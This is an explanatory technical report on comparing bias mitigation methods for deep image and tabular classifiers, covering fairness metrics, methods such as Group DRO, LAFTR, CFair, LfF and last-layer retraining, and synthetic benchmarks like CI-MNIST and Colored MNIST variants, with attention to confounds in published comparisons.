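# Comparing bias mitigation methods for deep classifiers: datasets, network architecture and transfer across models

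## What is being compared, and what must a fair comparison hold fixed?

Bias mitigation methods change a classifier's data, training objective or output to reduce differences in how it treats groups. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as blond or not blond for a photograph of a face, or income above or below 50,000 dollars for a census record. The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks. Each has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers (the internal representation), and a last layer, which computes the label from those numbers.

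New methods are usually presented with a table of results in which they beat older ones. Those results support the new method only if everything else was held fixed, which is difficult because the methods differ in the data they need and in how much of the network they change. Some use the sex or age of every person in the training set, while others use this information only for a small held-out set. Some change the whole network, and at least one changes only the last layer.

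### Ordinary training, and one case where it fails

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the network weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to y. Groups do not appear in the formula. ERM is the baseline for every method below.

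The usual example is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs annotated for 40 attributes. The task is to predict whether hair is blond or dark, and the sensitive attribute (the property across which the classifier should behave the same) is sex. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report the full split as 44% dark-haired women, 14% blond women, 41% dark-haired men and 1% blond men. The rule "a man is not blond" therefore holds for about 98% of the men. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A network that relies on it loses almost no average accuracy.

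Sagawa and colleagues used empirical risk minimization (ERM) to train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network for images. It reached 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% on blond men, the worst of the four groups. Its training accuracy on that group was 99.9%, so it had fitted the rare faces it was trained on but failed on most new ones of the same kind.

### The scores

Several scores can measure a failure like this, and they do not always agree. For example, a balanced test set has equal numbers in every combination of group and label, so half of each group is really positive. On such a set, a classifier might have a true positive rate of 0.9 in group A (it labels 90% of the real positives positive) and a false positive rate of 0.1 (it labels 10% of the real negatives positive). In group B, the rates might be 0.6 and 0.1. The classifier would then give a positive label to (0.9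 + 0.1)/2 = 50% of group A and (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 35% of group B. It would be right for 90% of group A and 75% of group B.

| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity score | One minus the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Equalized odds score | One minus the average of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate | 1 − (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.85 |
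| Accuracy gap | Difference in accuracy between groups | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst | 0.75, or 0.60 if groups also depend on the label |
| Unbiased accuracy | Mean of the group accuracies, each group weighted equally | 0.825 |

Worst-group accuracy has two values because "group" has two meanings in this literature. If a group is everyone who shares an attribute value, worst-group accuracy is 0.75, for group B. If a group is everyone who shares both an attribute value and a label, as in the CelebA work, it is 0.60, for the real positives in group B.

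The two parity scores agree here because of the particular numbers in the example. On a balanced test set, the demographic parity gap is half the absolute value of the sum of the between-group differences in the two rates, while the equalized odds gap is half the sum of their absolute values. Demographic parity can therefore hide differences that cancel out. If group B's rates were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, both groups would receive positive labels half the time. The demographic parity score would be a perfect 1 and the equalized odds score 0.9, but accuracy would still differ by ten points between the groups.

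It follows that on a balanced test set one classifier's demographic parity score cannot be lower than its equalized odds score, which gives readers a way to check published tables. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. For one method in their most imbalanced setting, they report 0.66 for demographic parity and 0.94 for equalized odds, a pair that no single classifier could produce. The likely reason is that they picked the best value of each metric separately over all tuning settings, and 0.94 is the mean of two such best values, 0.95 and 0.93, which may belong to different models.

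Demographic parity also penalises a correct classifier when the data are unbalanced. On CelebA's proportions, a perfect hair-colour classifier would label about 24% of the women and 2% of the men blond, so it would score about 0.78 on demographic parity but 1 on equalized odds. A classifier that labels everything positive gets a perfect 1 on both scores, with 50% accuracy on a balanced test. This is a crude case of levelling down (closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off). Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore look at each group's accuracy alongside the gap.

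Papers also use the same or similar names for different metrics. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) define equalized odds distance in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* as the sum of the two differences, so the example above would have a distance of 0.30 rather than the 0.15 given by averaging them. Kirichenko and colleagues calculate "mean accuracy" by weighting each group by its share of the training data, which gives blond men a weight of 1%, compared with 25% in unbiased accuracy.

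### Reweighting the training examples

The simplest mitigation method keeps the ERM formula and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) describes a version called group upweighting, where a group is a combination of attribute and label. Each example in group g gets the weight 1/n(g), where n(g) is the number of training examples in that group. CelebA has about 50 dark-haired men for every blond one, so a blond man's photograph counts about 50 times as much as a dark-haired man's. Sagawa and colleagues get the same effect by sampling each group with equal probability.

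These weights stay fixed throughout training. Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation) lets them move. Write L(g, θ) for the average loss in group g; the objective is then

minimise over θ the largest L(g, θ) among all groups g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, with the weights summing to one. At each step it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the network with each example's loss multiplied by its group's weight. Training therefore focuses on the group with the highest current loss, which need not be the smallest group.

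Sagawa and colleagues searched the same grid of penalty strengths and stopping times for ERM, upweighting and Group DRO. On CelebA, ERM reached 47.8% worst-group accuracy, upweighting 83.3% and Group DRO 88.9%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, upweighting did worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Theory also gives a reason not to expect upweighting and Group DRO to match. If the loss is a convex function of the model's weights, some fixed weighting of the groups reproduces the Group DRO solution, but neural network losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where every fixed weighting leaves a worst loss of 1.0 and Group DRO reduces it to 0.6.

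Both methods can lose their effect when a large network pushes the loss on every training example close to zero, because every group's loss is then close to zero and how one weights the groups hardly matters. With standard settings, Group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. The two separated only with a much stronger L2 penalty, a term that keeps the network's weights small. Group DRO then rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

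A fair comparison searches equally hard for good settings for each method, then lets each use the penalty that suits it. Requiring the same penalty for both would have greatly exaggerated Group DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, while Group DRO reached 84.6%. Group DRO's gain is 63 points when both methods use the strong penalty, but about 25 points when ERM uses its better setting.

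Upweighting and Group DRO both need a group label for every training example but no group labels at inference. They leave the architecture unchanged and affect the whole network, because every update uses the reweighted loss.

### Removing the attribute from the representation

Another family of methods works on the encoder. If the encoder's internal representation carried no information about sex, no last layer could use sex, whatever that layer was trained to predict.

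LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, pursues this with an adversary, a second network that predicts the sensitive attribute from the representation. There are three networks, the encoder, the classifier and the adversary, and optionally a decoder that rebuilds the input. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise, and the adversary maximises,

α × classification loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's score

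The coefficients α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, preservation of the input and fairness. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is one minus the sum of its average errors in the two groups, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Training alternates between one update to the encoder, classifier and decoder with the adversary fixed, and one update to the adversary with the rest fixed.

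The method guarantees that the demographic parity gap of any classifier using the same representation is no larger than the best possible adversary's score. This includes classifiers that somebody else trains later for a different task. In the worked example, suppose the adversary predicts "group A" whenever the classifier outputs a positive label and "group B" otherwise. It is right for 50% of group A and 65% of group B, so its score is 0.50 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.15, which is the demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as well, so the gap can't exceed its score. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the correct label, and its score averages errors within each combination of group and label.

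The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but training may produce a weaker one. After training, Reddy and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted a fresh classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. On balanced digit data, it recovered the background colour 91% of the time from a plain multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and at least 99% of the time from LAFTR. On Adult, a set of census records with age as the sensitive attribute, LAFTR hid the attribute better than the perceptron did, with recovery rates of 52% to 60% against 66%. They suspect that methods in this family get fairer scores mostly because their losses balance the groups, and less because they remove the sensitive attribute from the representation.

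*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) introduces CFair, a conditional version of the idea that avoids a drawback of complete removal. By an earlier theorem of Zhao and Gordon, if the representation is independent of the attribute, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates (the share of each group that is really positive). In CelebA that difference is about 0.22, so a hair-colour classifier on such a representation would be wrong for at least 11% of one sex. CFair lets the representation differ between the sexes overall, as long as it looks the same for blond men and blond women, and the same for dark-haired men and dark-haired women.

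That calls for two adversaries, one for each class label. The encoder and classifier minimise, and the adversaries maximise,

BER(label) − λ × [BER(attribute, among negatives) + BER(attribute, among positives)]

BER, the balanced error rate, is the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The adversaries raise the expression by making fewer errors, and the encoder lowers it by increasing their errors. If the alignment is perfect, every classifier built on the representation satisfies equalized odds and has a demographic parity gap no larger than the difference in base rates.

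CFair also changes the classifier's own loss from average error to balanced error. That change alone can raise accuracy on a balanced test set when the training labels are imbalanced, as in Adult, where a quarter of the training records are positive. On a balanced test with balanced ages, Reddy and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for CFair and 78% for the plain perceptron. A variant of CFair with both adversaries but the ordinary classification loss also scored 78%. The four-point gain therefore seems to come from class weighting, which one could add to ERM with one line of code.

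FFVAE, by Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, puts the attribute in a known place so that it can be cut out later. It builds on the variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder pair trained to compress inputs and rebuild them. The compressed code has two parts: b, with one dimension for each sensitive attribute, and z, for everything else. Training maximises

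reconstruction + α × predictiveness − γ × dependence − distance from the prior

The reconstruction term rewards rebuilding the input from z and b, and the predictiveness term rewards each dimension of b for matching its own attribute. An adversary estimates the dependence term, which measures how far the dimensions of b are from being independent of one another and of z. The last term keeps the code close to a simple reference distribution. To make the code fair with respect to sex, one then deletes the sex dimension or replaces it with noise, and for sex and age together one deletes both dimensions. A classifier trained afterwards on the frozen encoder's output predicts the label.

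The terms of FFVAE's objective conflict when the attribute and the label are correlated, and Reddy and colleagues found training unstable at high γ for that reason. On Adult, they could still recover age 93% of the time from the part of the code that should not contain it. Unlike the encoders in LAFTR and CFair, FFVAE's encoder receives no signal from the task label, so a loss of accuracy relative to those methods may be due to the missing signal and have nothing to do with fairness.

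All these encoder methods require the attribute for every training example. Only LAFTR can also require it for prediction, because it permits an encoder that takes the attribute (a person's group) as an extra input. Comparing that version with methods that don't use this input is unfair.

### Training without group labels

Explicit methods receive labels for the bias during training, while implicit methods do not. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) introduced Learning from Failure (LfF), the best known implicit method here. They noticed that when a spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one, a network fits the examples that follow the spurious correlation early in training and the exceptions only later. An example that stays difficult is therefore probably an exception.

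LfF trains two networks side by side. The first is biased on purpose. Its loss is the generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The effect is to multiply the usual update for each example by p^q. With q at 0.7, an example the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. Easy examples dominate, and the network settles on the easy feature. The second network, the one that is kept, trains on the ordinary loss with a weight on each example:

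weight = loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of second network)

If the biased network's loss on a blond man is 2.0 and the second network's is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. For a dark-haired man with losses of 0.05 and 0.20, the weight is 0.2.

LfF's advantage over ERM on coloured digits depended on deliberately biasing its first network. When colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, ERM had an unbiased accuracy of 50.3% and LfF 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss instead, LfF's accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than ERM's.

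On CelebA hair colour, Nam and colleagues report 84.2% unbiased accuracy for LfF, close to the 85.4% of Group DRO, which uses the sex labels. For heavy makeup, the ranking depends on the metric. LfF has higher unbiased accuracy (66.2% against 64.9%), but Group DRO is more accurate on the examples that break the correlation (50.2% against 45.5%). As they point out, Group DRO optimises the worst group rather than the average over groups, so a comparison on either metric favours one of the two methods by design.

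LfF needs no group labels to train either of its networks, only the assumption that the bias is the easier thing to learn. However, Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this field use group-labelled data for tuning, including those that train without it. If the budget is counted in runs, LfF also gets about twice as much computation as ERM, because it updates two full networks in every run.

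### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes the network least. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM on the full, unbalanced data, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set in which every group has the same size. To build that set, they keep all examples of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each of the others. They fit the new layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced samples and average the results. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning.

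This can work only if the ERM encoder has already learned the real feature, which they tested on Waterbirds. An ERM network trained on images whose backgrounds matched the bird 95% of the time had 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. When the same network was tested on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, it reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even when the backgrounds matched every time in training, accuracy rose from 38.4% on the original backgrounds to 94% on grey. The encoder therefore represented the bird well, and the errors arose because the last layer gave the background too much weight. But when the spurious feature was both perfectly predictive and far simpler than the real one (a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck), a new last layer could no longer recover the real feature with high accuracy.

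On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% but lowered mean accuracy by four points. Group DRO reached a similar worst-group accuracy, 88.9%, in the same table, but the two methods used different information. Both trained on the hair colour of every person in the training set. Group DRO also needed the sex of each of those people, while DFR needed it only for people in the validation set. However, DFR also fits weights on validation data that Group DRO uses only to choose settings, so neither method uses strictly more information than the other.

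| Method | Group labels needed to fit the model | Part of the network it changes | Settings of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | All training examples | Whole network, through the loss | None, but needs strong regularisation |
| Group DRO | All training examples | Whole network, through the loss | Step size for the group weights; optional allowance for small groups |
| LAFTR | All training examples | Encoder, with one adversary during training | α, β, γ |
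| CFair | All training examples | Encoder and classification loss, with two adversaries during training | λ |
| FFVAE | All examples used to train the encoder | Encoder, then a separate classifier | α, γ |
| LfF | None | Whole network, with a second one during training | q |
| DFR | A held-out set only | Last layer | Strength of the L1 penalty |

The third column matters for comparisons across networks. DFR keeps the features the ERM encoder learned, including any from earlier training on other images, so its score partly measures that encoder. FFVAE needs a decoder to match its encoder. In the digit experiments of Reddy and colleagues, FFVAE had a convolutional encoder while LAFTR and CFair had fully connected ones, so differences between FFVAE and the other two can't be attributed to the method alone.

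### What can produce a false difference

Nam and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 to predict hair colour on CelebA and reported unbiased accuracy. In the first paper, the ERM baseline scores 70.3% and LfF scores 84.2%. In the second, which reports a single run, ERM scores 80.3% and LfF 77.8%. LfF is therefore about 14 points better than ERM in the first paper but 2.5 points worse in the second, and ERM's own score differs by 10 points between the two. Six things can cause differences like these even when the methods are equally good.

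- Data: papers use one dataset name for different tasks, and Shrestha and colleagues note that Colored MNIST (digits with spurious colours) has two classes in some papers and ten in others.
- Network: a larger or better pretrained network can raise a score by itself, yet one paper set its ResNet-50 results on CelebA beside earlier ResNet-18 results without allowing for the change.
- Tuning: Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and learning rate moves both accuracy and fairness, so a method with a thorough search behind it can beat an ERM baseline left at its defaults on the strength of the search alone.
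- Information: a method that receives group labels for every training example, or fits weights on the validation set, has an advantage over one that does not, and the advantage can pass for a better algorithm.
- Metric: a method tends to do well on the quantity it optimises, so the choice between worst-group accuracy, unbiased accuracy and a parity score can decide the order.
- Seed: the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its data change the result, and when Reddy and colleagues trained every model three times, almost all of them varied noticeably, LAFTR least.

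## How are datasets with a controlled bias built?

The makers of a controlled bias dataset set the strength and kind of bias themselves, so they can change one factor and leave the others alone. With CelebA, by contrast, a method might fail on blond men because there are so few of them or because sex predicts hair colour so well, and researchers can't tell which. Adding photographs of blond men would both raise their number and weaken the link between sex and hair colour.

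Most datasets with a controlled bias start from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Even simple networks recognise nearly all of the digits, so a low score is unlikely to come from the difficulty of the task. Because the images have no colour, researchers can add it and control how strongly it correlates with the label.

### CI-MNIST

Reddy and colleagues built CI-MNIST ("correlated and imbalanced MNIST") to compare LAFTR, CFair and FFVAE with ordinary networks. The label is whether the digit is even (the positive class) or odd. The background is red or blue with some random noise, and blue marks the disadvantaged group. They also padded each image from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and put a 4 × 4 grey box in the strip above the digit, in the middle of either the left or the right half.

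Two pairs of numbers set the bias in the training set. The colour ratio gives the share of even digits and the share of odd digits that have a blue background. The position ratio does the same for boxes on the left. At (0.5, 0.5) a feature is unrelated to the label, and at (1, 0) it predicts the label perfectly. The published code, *Codebase for Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, now also allows more than two background colours and box positions.

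The benchmark has four settings:

| Setting | Change in the training set | Ratios | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue becomes rare among even and odd digits alike | Colour (0.1, 0.1), (0.01, 0.01), (0.001, 0.001) | Background |
| 2 | Blue becomes rare among even digits and common among odd ones | Colour (0.1, 0.9), (0.01, 0.99) | Background |
| 3 | The box is mostly on the left for even digits and on the right for odd ones | Position (0.75, 0.25), (0.9, 0.1) | Background |
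| 4 | As in setting 3 | As in setting 3 | Box position |

Every setting uses a test set of 10,000 images, balanced between even and odd, red and blue, and left and right. Any change in score between settings must therefore come from training.

The training set has 50,000 images, half of them even, which gives these counts:

| Colour ratio | Blue even | Red even | Blue odd | Red odd | Training accuracy of the best colour-only rule |
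|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2,500 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 22,500 | 50% |
| (0.001, 0.001) | 25 | 24,975 | 25 | 24,975 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 90% |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 250 | 24,750 | 24,750 | 250 | 99% |

At (0.1, 0.9), a classifier that ignores the digit and labels red images even and blue ones odd is right for 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, but for only half of the balanced test set. With even as the positive label, its true and false positive rates are both 1 for red images and both 0 for blue ones. The colours differ by 1 on both rates, so the equalized odds score is 0. Accuracy by colour would not reveal this bias, since the classifier is right for half the images of each colour. The classifier gets every blue even digit and every red odd digit wrong, so worst-group accuracy reveals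 the bias only if the groups are defined by label as well as colour.

Trained networks can come close to this rule. At (0.01, 0.99), Reddy and colleagues' ordinary networks had 56% accuracy on the balanced test and equalized odds scores of at most 0.15.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A classifier may do badly on a group because the group is a small share of the data or has few examples in absolute terms, or because the attribute predicts the label or fills much of the image. CI-MNIST can vary each of these factors, though not always independently.

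The effect of correlation is the easiest to isolate, because the ratios (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both leave 2,500 images in each of the two smallest combinations of colour and label. Colour is unrelated to the label in the first case and predicts it 90% of the time in the second. CFair's accuracy was 93% at (0.1, 0.1) and 82% at (0.1, 0.9), and its equalized odds score fell from 0.95 to 0.67. For the version of LAFTR that targets equalized odds, accuracy fell from 96% to 92% and the score from 0.98 to 0.85. With 250 images in the smallest combinations, the same version of LAFTR had 96% accuracy without the correlation and 65% with it. Rare combinations did far more damage when colour predicted the label, since a network gains nothing in training by using colour when it is uninformative.

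The size of the biased feature matters too, but here the evidence is less clean. The box covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, while the background covers most of what the digit leaves free. Settings 2 and 4 can both tie the sensitive attribute to the label at 90%:

| Method | Equalized odds score, background tied to label | Equalized odds score, box tied to label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron | 0.65 | 0.76 |
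| CFair | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| FFVAE | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| LAFTR (equalized odds version) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that a more dominant feature causes more bias. The difference is in this direction in all four rows, but for LAFTR it is only 0.02. One feature is also a colour and the other a location, so a network may learn one more easily for reasons unrelated to size. Changing only the size of the box would be a better test. Reddy and colleagues tried several box sizes and colours while designing the dataset, and chose features that networks detect easily but have difficulty removing. CI-MNIST is therefore deliberately difficult for mitigation methods, and we cannot infer from a failure there how often they fail elsewhere.

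Real data rarely allow comparisons this close. For the Adult census records, Reddy and colleagues could only approximate the ratios by moving the age cut-off, and one balanced test set had just 208 people.

### Scarcity or imbalance

Setting 1 has 50,000 training images, so making blue rarer also leaves fewer blue images. This mixes imbalance (a small share) with scarcity (a small number). To separate the two, Reddy and colleagues kept the colour ratio at (0.001, 0.001) and made the dataset 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. They trained both a plain convolutional network (CNN) by ERM and a version of LAFTR designed to equalise false positive rates.

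| Size of dataset | Blue images per class | CNN: accuracy on blue | CNN: equalized odds | LAFTR: accuracy on blue | LAFTR: equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 88% | 0.92 | 89% | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 250 | 95% | 0.97 | 83% | 0.85 |
| 100 times | 2,500 | 82% | 0.84 | 89% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 times | 25,000 | 82% | 0.83 | 93% | 0.94 |

Accuracy on red stayed between 97% and 99% throughout. Reddy and colleagues infer that scarce data is the main problem for LAFTR, because LAFTR improves with more data, and that imbalance is the main problem for the CNN, because the CNN cannot benefit from the extra images.

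That reading fits the first and last rows better than the middle rows. The CNN did best at 10 times the data and then fell below its starting point, whereas a network limited only by imbalance should have stayed roughly level. LAFTR lost six points on blue at 10 times the data, then recovered.

The runs from setting 1 allow another check, because they include cases with the same number of blue images but a larger blue share:

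| Blue images per class | Blue share | CNN: accuracy on blue | LAFTR: accuracy on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 250 | 0.1% | 95% | 83% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 82% | 89% |

With 250 blue images per class, cutting their share tenfold lowered LAFTR's score by nine points and left the CNN's unchanged, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. With 2,500 blue images per class, the lower share reduced both scores, the CNN's more. Imbalance can therefore hurt either model, so the experiment does not support a clear division between them.

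There are other reasons for caution. LAFTR's encoder is fully connected and the CNN's is convolutional, so the contrast may be due as much to the network as to the mitigation method. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so a training set of 50 million images must reuse each one hundreds of times. The length of training probably changed too, because training in these experiments usually stops after five passes over the data without improvement, and one pass over the largest set covers 1,000 times as many images as one over the original.

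### Biased MNIST

CI-MNIST ties one feature to the label at a time. Most standard benchmarks for bias mitigation in computer vision also use a single artificial bias, as Sarridis (2025) points out in *BAdd*. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST to test many biases at once. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid with a digit in one cell, and the task is to name the digit. Seven other properties vary: the digit's colour, size and position, the background texture and its colour, and the letters alongside the digit and their colour.

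Each digit has a preferred value of each property. The bias probability is the chance that an image shows its digit's preferred value. It is 0.7 in the training set and 0.1 in the test set, which is chance level for ten possible values.

The probability of 0.7 is lower than the 0.99 of other datasets, but the seven properties together predict the digit more reliably than any one of them does. If the properties vary independently, 8% of the training images have all seven preferred values (0.7 to the seventh power), and about 11 images in 50,000 have none. In 87% of images, at least four of the seven properties indicate the right digit. Choosing the digit indicated by the most properties, without using the digit's shape, would therefore be right at least 87% of the time in training and about 10% of the time in the test.

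Shrestha and colleagues compared seven methods on Biased MNIST, on CelebA hair colour and on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Within each dataset, every method had the same network and the same procedure for choosing settings. Five of the methods are explicit (trained with bias labels):

- group upweighting
- Group DRO
- the method of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in several training environments at once
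- the method of *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), which trains the encoder against a network that predicts the bias
- RUBi, which uses a deliberately biased side branch to shift training towards examples that the bias does not solve

The two implicit methods are LfF and spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs so that one strong feature does not stop the network from learning the others.

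LfF ranked first on Biased MNIST but fell slightly behind ERM on CelebA. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), which introduces a rival method, DebiAN, offers one explanation. All seven biases in Biased MNIST are equally strong, whereas real biases probably differ in strength, and LfF finds only the most salient one.

To show this, the DebiAN paper introduces Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background have separate colours, each tied to the digit with a different strength. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, report these accuracies:

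| Method | Both colours match the digit | Only the left matches | Only the right matches | Neither matches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| DebiAN | 100.0% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% |

The ERM network relies on the left colour, so it is nearly always right when that colour matches and mostly wrong when it doesn't. LfF removes this reliance but depends almost entirely on the right colour instead. It would therefore have looked very successful in a test that varied only the left colour. When neither colour helps, LfF does no better than ERM.

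### Biases without labels

Explicit methods can act only on labelled biases. Shrestha and colleagues used Biased MNIST and GQA to study unlabelled biases, and found that classifiers trained with mitigation methods still exploit them.

Settings 3 and 4 of CI-MNIST use the same kind of training set and differ only in which attribute the method receives as the sensitive one. In setting 3, the box position predicts the label 90% of the time, while CFair receives the background colour as the sensitive attribute. Its accuracy on the balanced test was 85%, compared with 94% when neither feature was informative, so it had learned to rely on the box. Its equalized odds score was still 0.95, because that score compares red images with blue ones and the errors due to the box fall on both colours about equally.

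In setting 4, CFair received labels for the box position instead. Its equalized odds score for the box was 0.99, against 0.76 for the plain perceptron. Both had an accuracy of 87%, so CFair spread the errors evenly between left and right without reducing their number. Labelling the box did not help FFVAE. Its accuracy was 90% with background labels and 76% with box labels, and a new classifier could still recover the box position perfectly from the part of FFVAE's code that should have excluded it.

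Labelling every bias creates a different problem, because the number of groups multiplies. *OccamNets*, a later paper by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), puts images into the same group only if they share the digit and the value of every biased property. The original Biased MNIST has about ten values per property, so this definition allows some 100 million groups for 50,000 images. The ten groups in which every property matches the digit would have about 400 images each. About 35% of the images have three or more properties that don't match, and such an image is usually alone in its group. Group upweighting would then weight it about 400 times as heavily as an image in which every property matches, so a few unusual images could dominate training.

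Shrestha and colleagues divided GQA into increasingly many groups, up to 133,328. At each training step, Group DRO computes new losses only for the groups in the current batch, so with 128 examples per batch it would need more than 1,000 steps to cover every group once. From these experiments, they conclude that existing methods do not scale to many forms of bias.

### One name, several datasets

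Colour was the first bias that researchers added to MNIST in this way, and "Colored MNIST" now refers to a family of different tasks. In *Learning Not to Learn* (December 2018), each of the ten digits has its own mean colour, and each training image takes its colour from a normal distribution around its digit's mean. The smaller the variance, the more reliably colour predicts the digit, because the colours of different digits overlap less. Each test image takes one of the ten mean colours at random.

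Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, used nearly the same recipe a few months later and added a measure of how biased the result is:

bias = 1 − (lowest loss achievable from the feature alone) / (entropy of the labels)

The entropy is the loss of a classifier that uses only the frequency of each label. The measure is 0 if the feature carries no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. For CI-MNIST's background colour, the measure is 0 at every ratio in setting 1, 0.53 at (0.1, 0.9) and 0.92 at (0.01, 0.99).

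In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on coloured digits and tested on two sets, one with the same link between colour and class and one with the original grey digits. When the link was strongest, accuracy on the grey digits fell almost to 10%, the level of guessing. Accuracy on the coloured test set remained high, so anyone with only that set would have thought the network could recognise digits. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because colour and digit would be just as strongly linked in them.

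REPAIR reduces a dataset's bias by weighting the examples so that a classifier that sees only the biased feature does as badly as possible, then keeping the examples with high weights. On UCF101, a standard collection of videos of human actions, a network that classifies single frames beat one that combines several moments of the video. After REPAIR removed the half of the videos that were easiest to recognise from a still image, the network that combines several moments did better. Bias in a benchmark can therefore change which architecture performs best, even in studies that aren't about bias.

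*Invariant Risk Minimization* turned Colored MNIST into a task with two classes, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and two colours, red and green, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Colour agrees with the resulting label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that reads every digit correctly therefore scores 75%, while one that uses only colour scores 80% to 90% in training and 10% in the test environment.

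Here, unlike in CI-MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does. By the measure of Li and Vasconcelos, colour scores 0.28 and 0.53 in the two training environments and the digit only 0.19, so a network that relies on colour is using the better predictor in its training data. In CI-MNIST the labels are clean and the digit determines them completely, so a network that relies on colour is using an easier feature instead of a perfect predictor.

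Later papers changed the task again. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019) colours both the digit and the background, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) keeps only three digits, and *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) returns to classifying digits as even or odd.

| Version of Colored MNIST | Classes | Colour in training | Colour in the test |
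|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Not to Learn* | Ten digits | Drawn around a mean colour for each digit | Random mean colour |
| Li and Vasconcelos | Ten digits | Drawn around a mean colour for each digit | Same link as in training; also grey digits |
| *Invariant Risk Minimization* | 0–4 or 5–9, with 25% of labels flipped | Red or green, agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time | Agrees 10% of the time |
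| *Predicting with High Correlation Features* | Ten digits | Two digit colours and two background colours per class | Random |
| *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* | 5, 6 or 9 | Two colours per digit | Three sets: same colours, new colours, colours swapped between digits |
| *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* | Even or odd, with 25% of labels flipped | Red or green, on the digit or the background | Link reversed |

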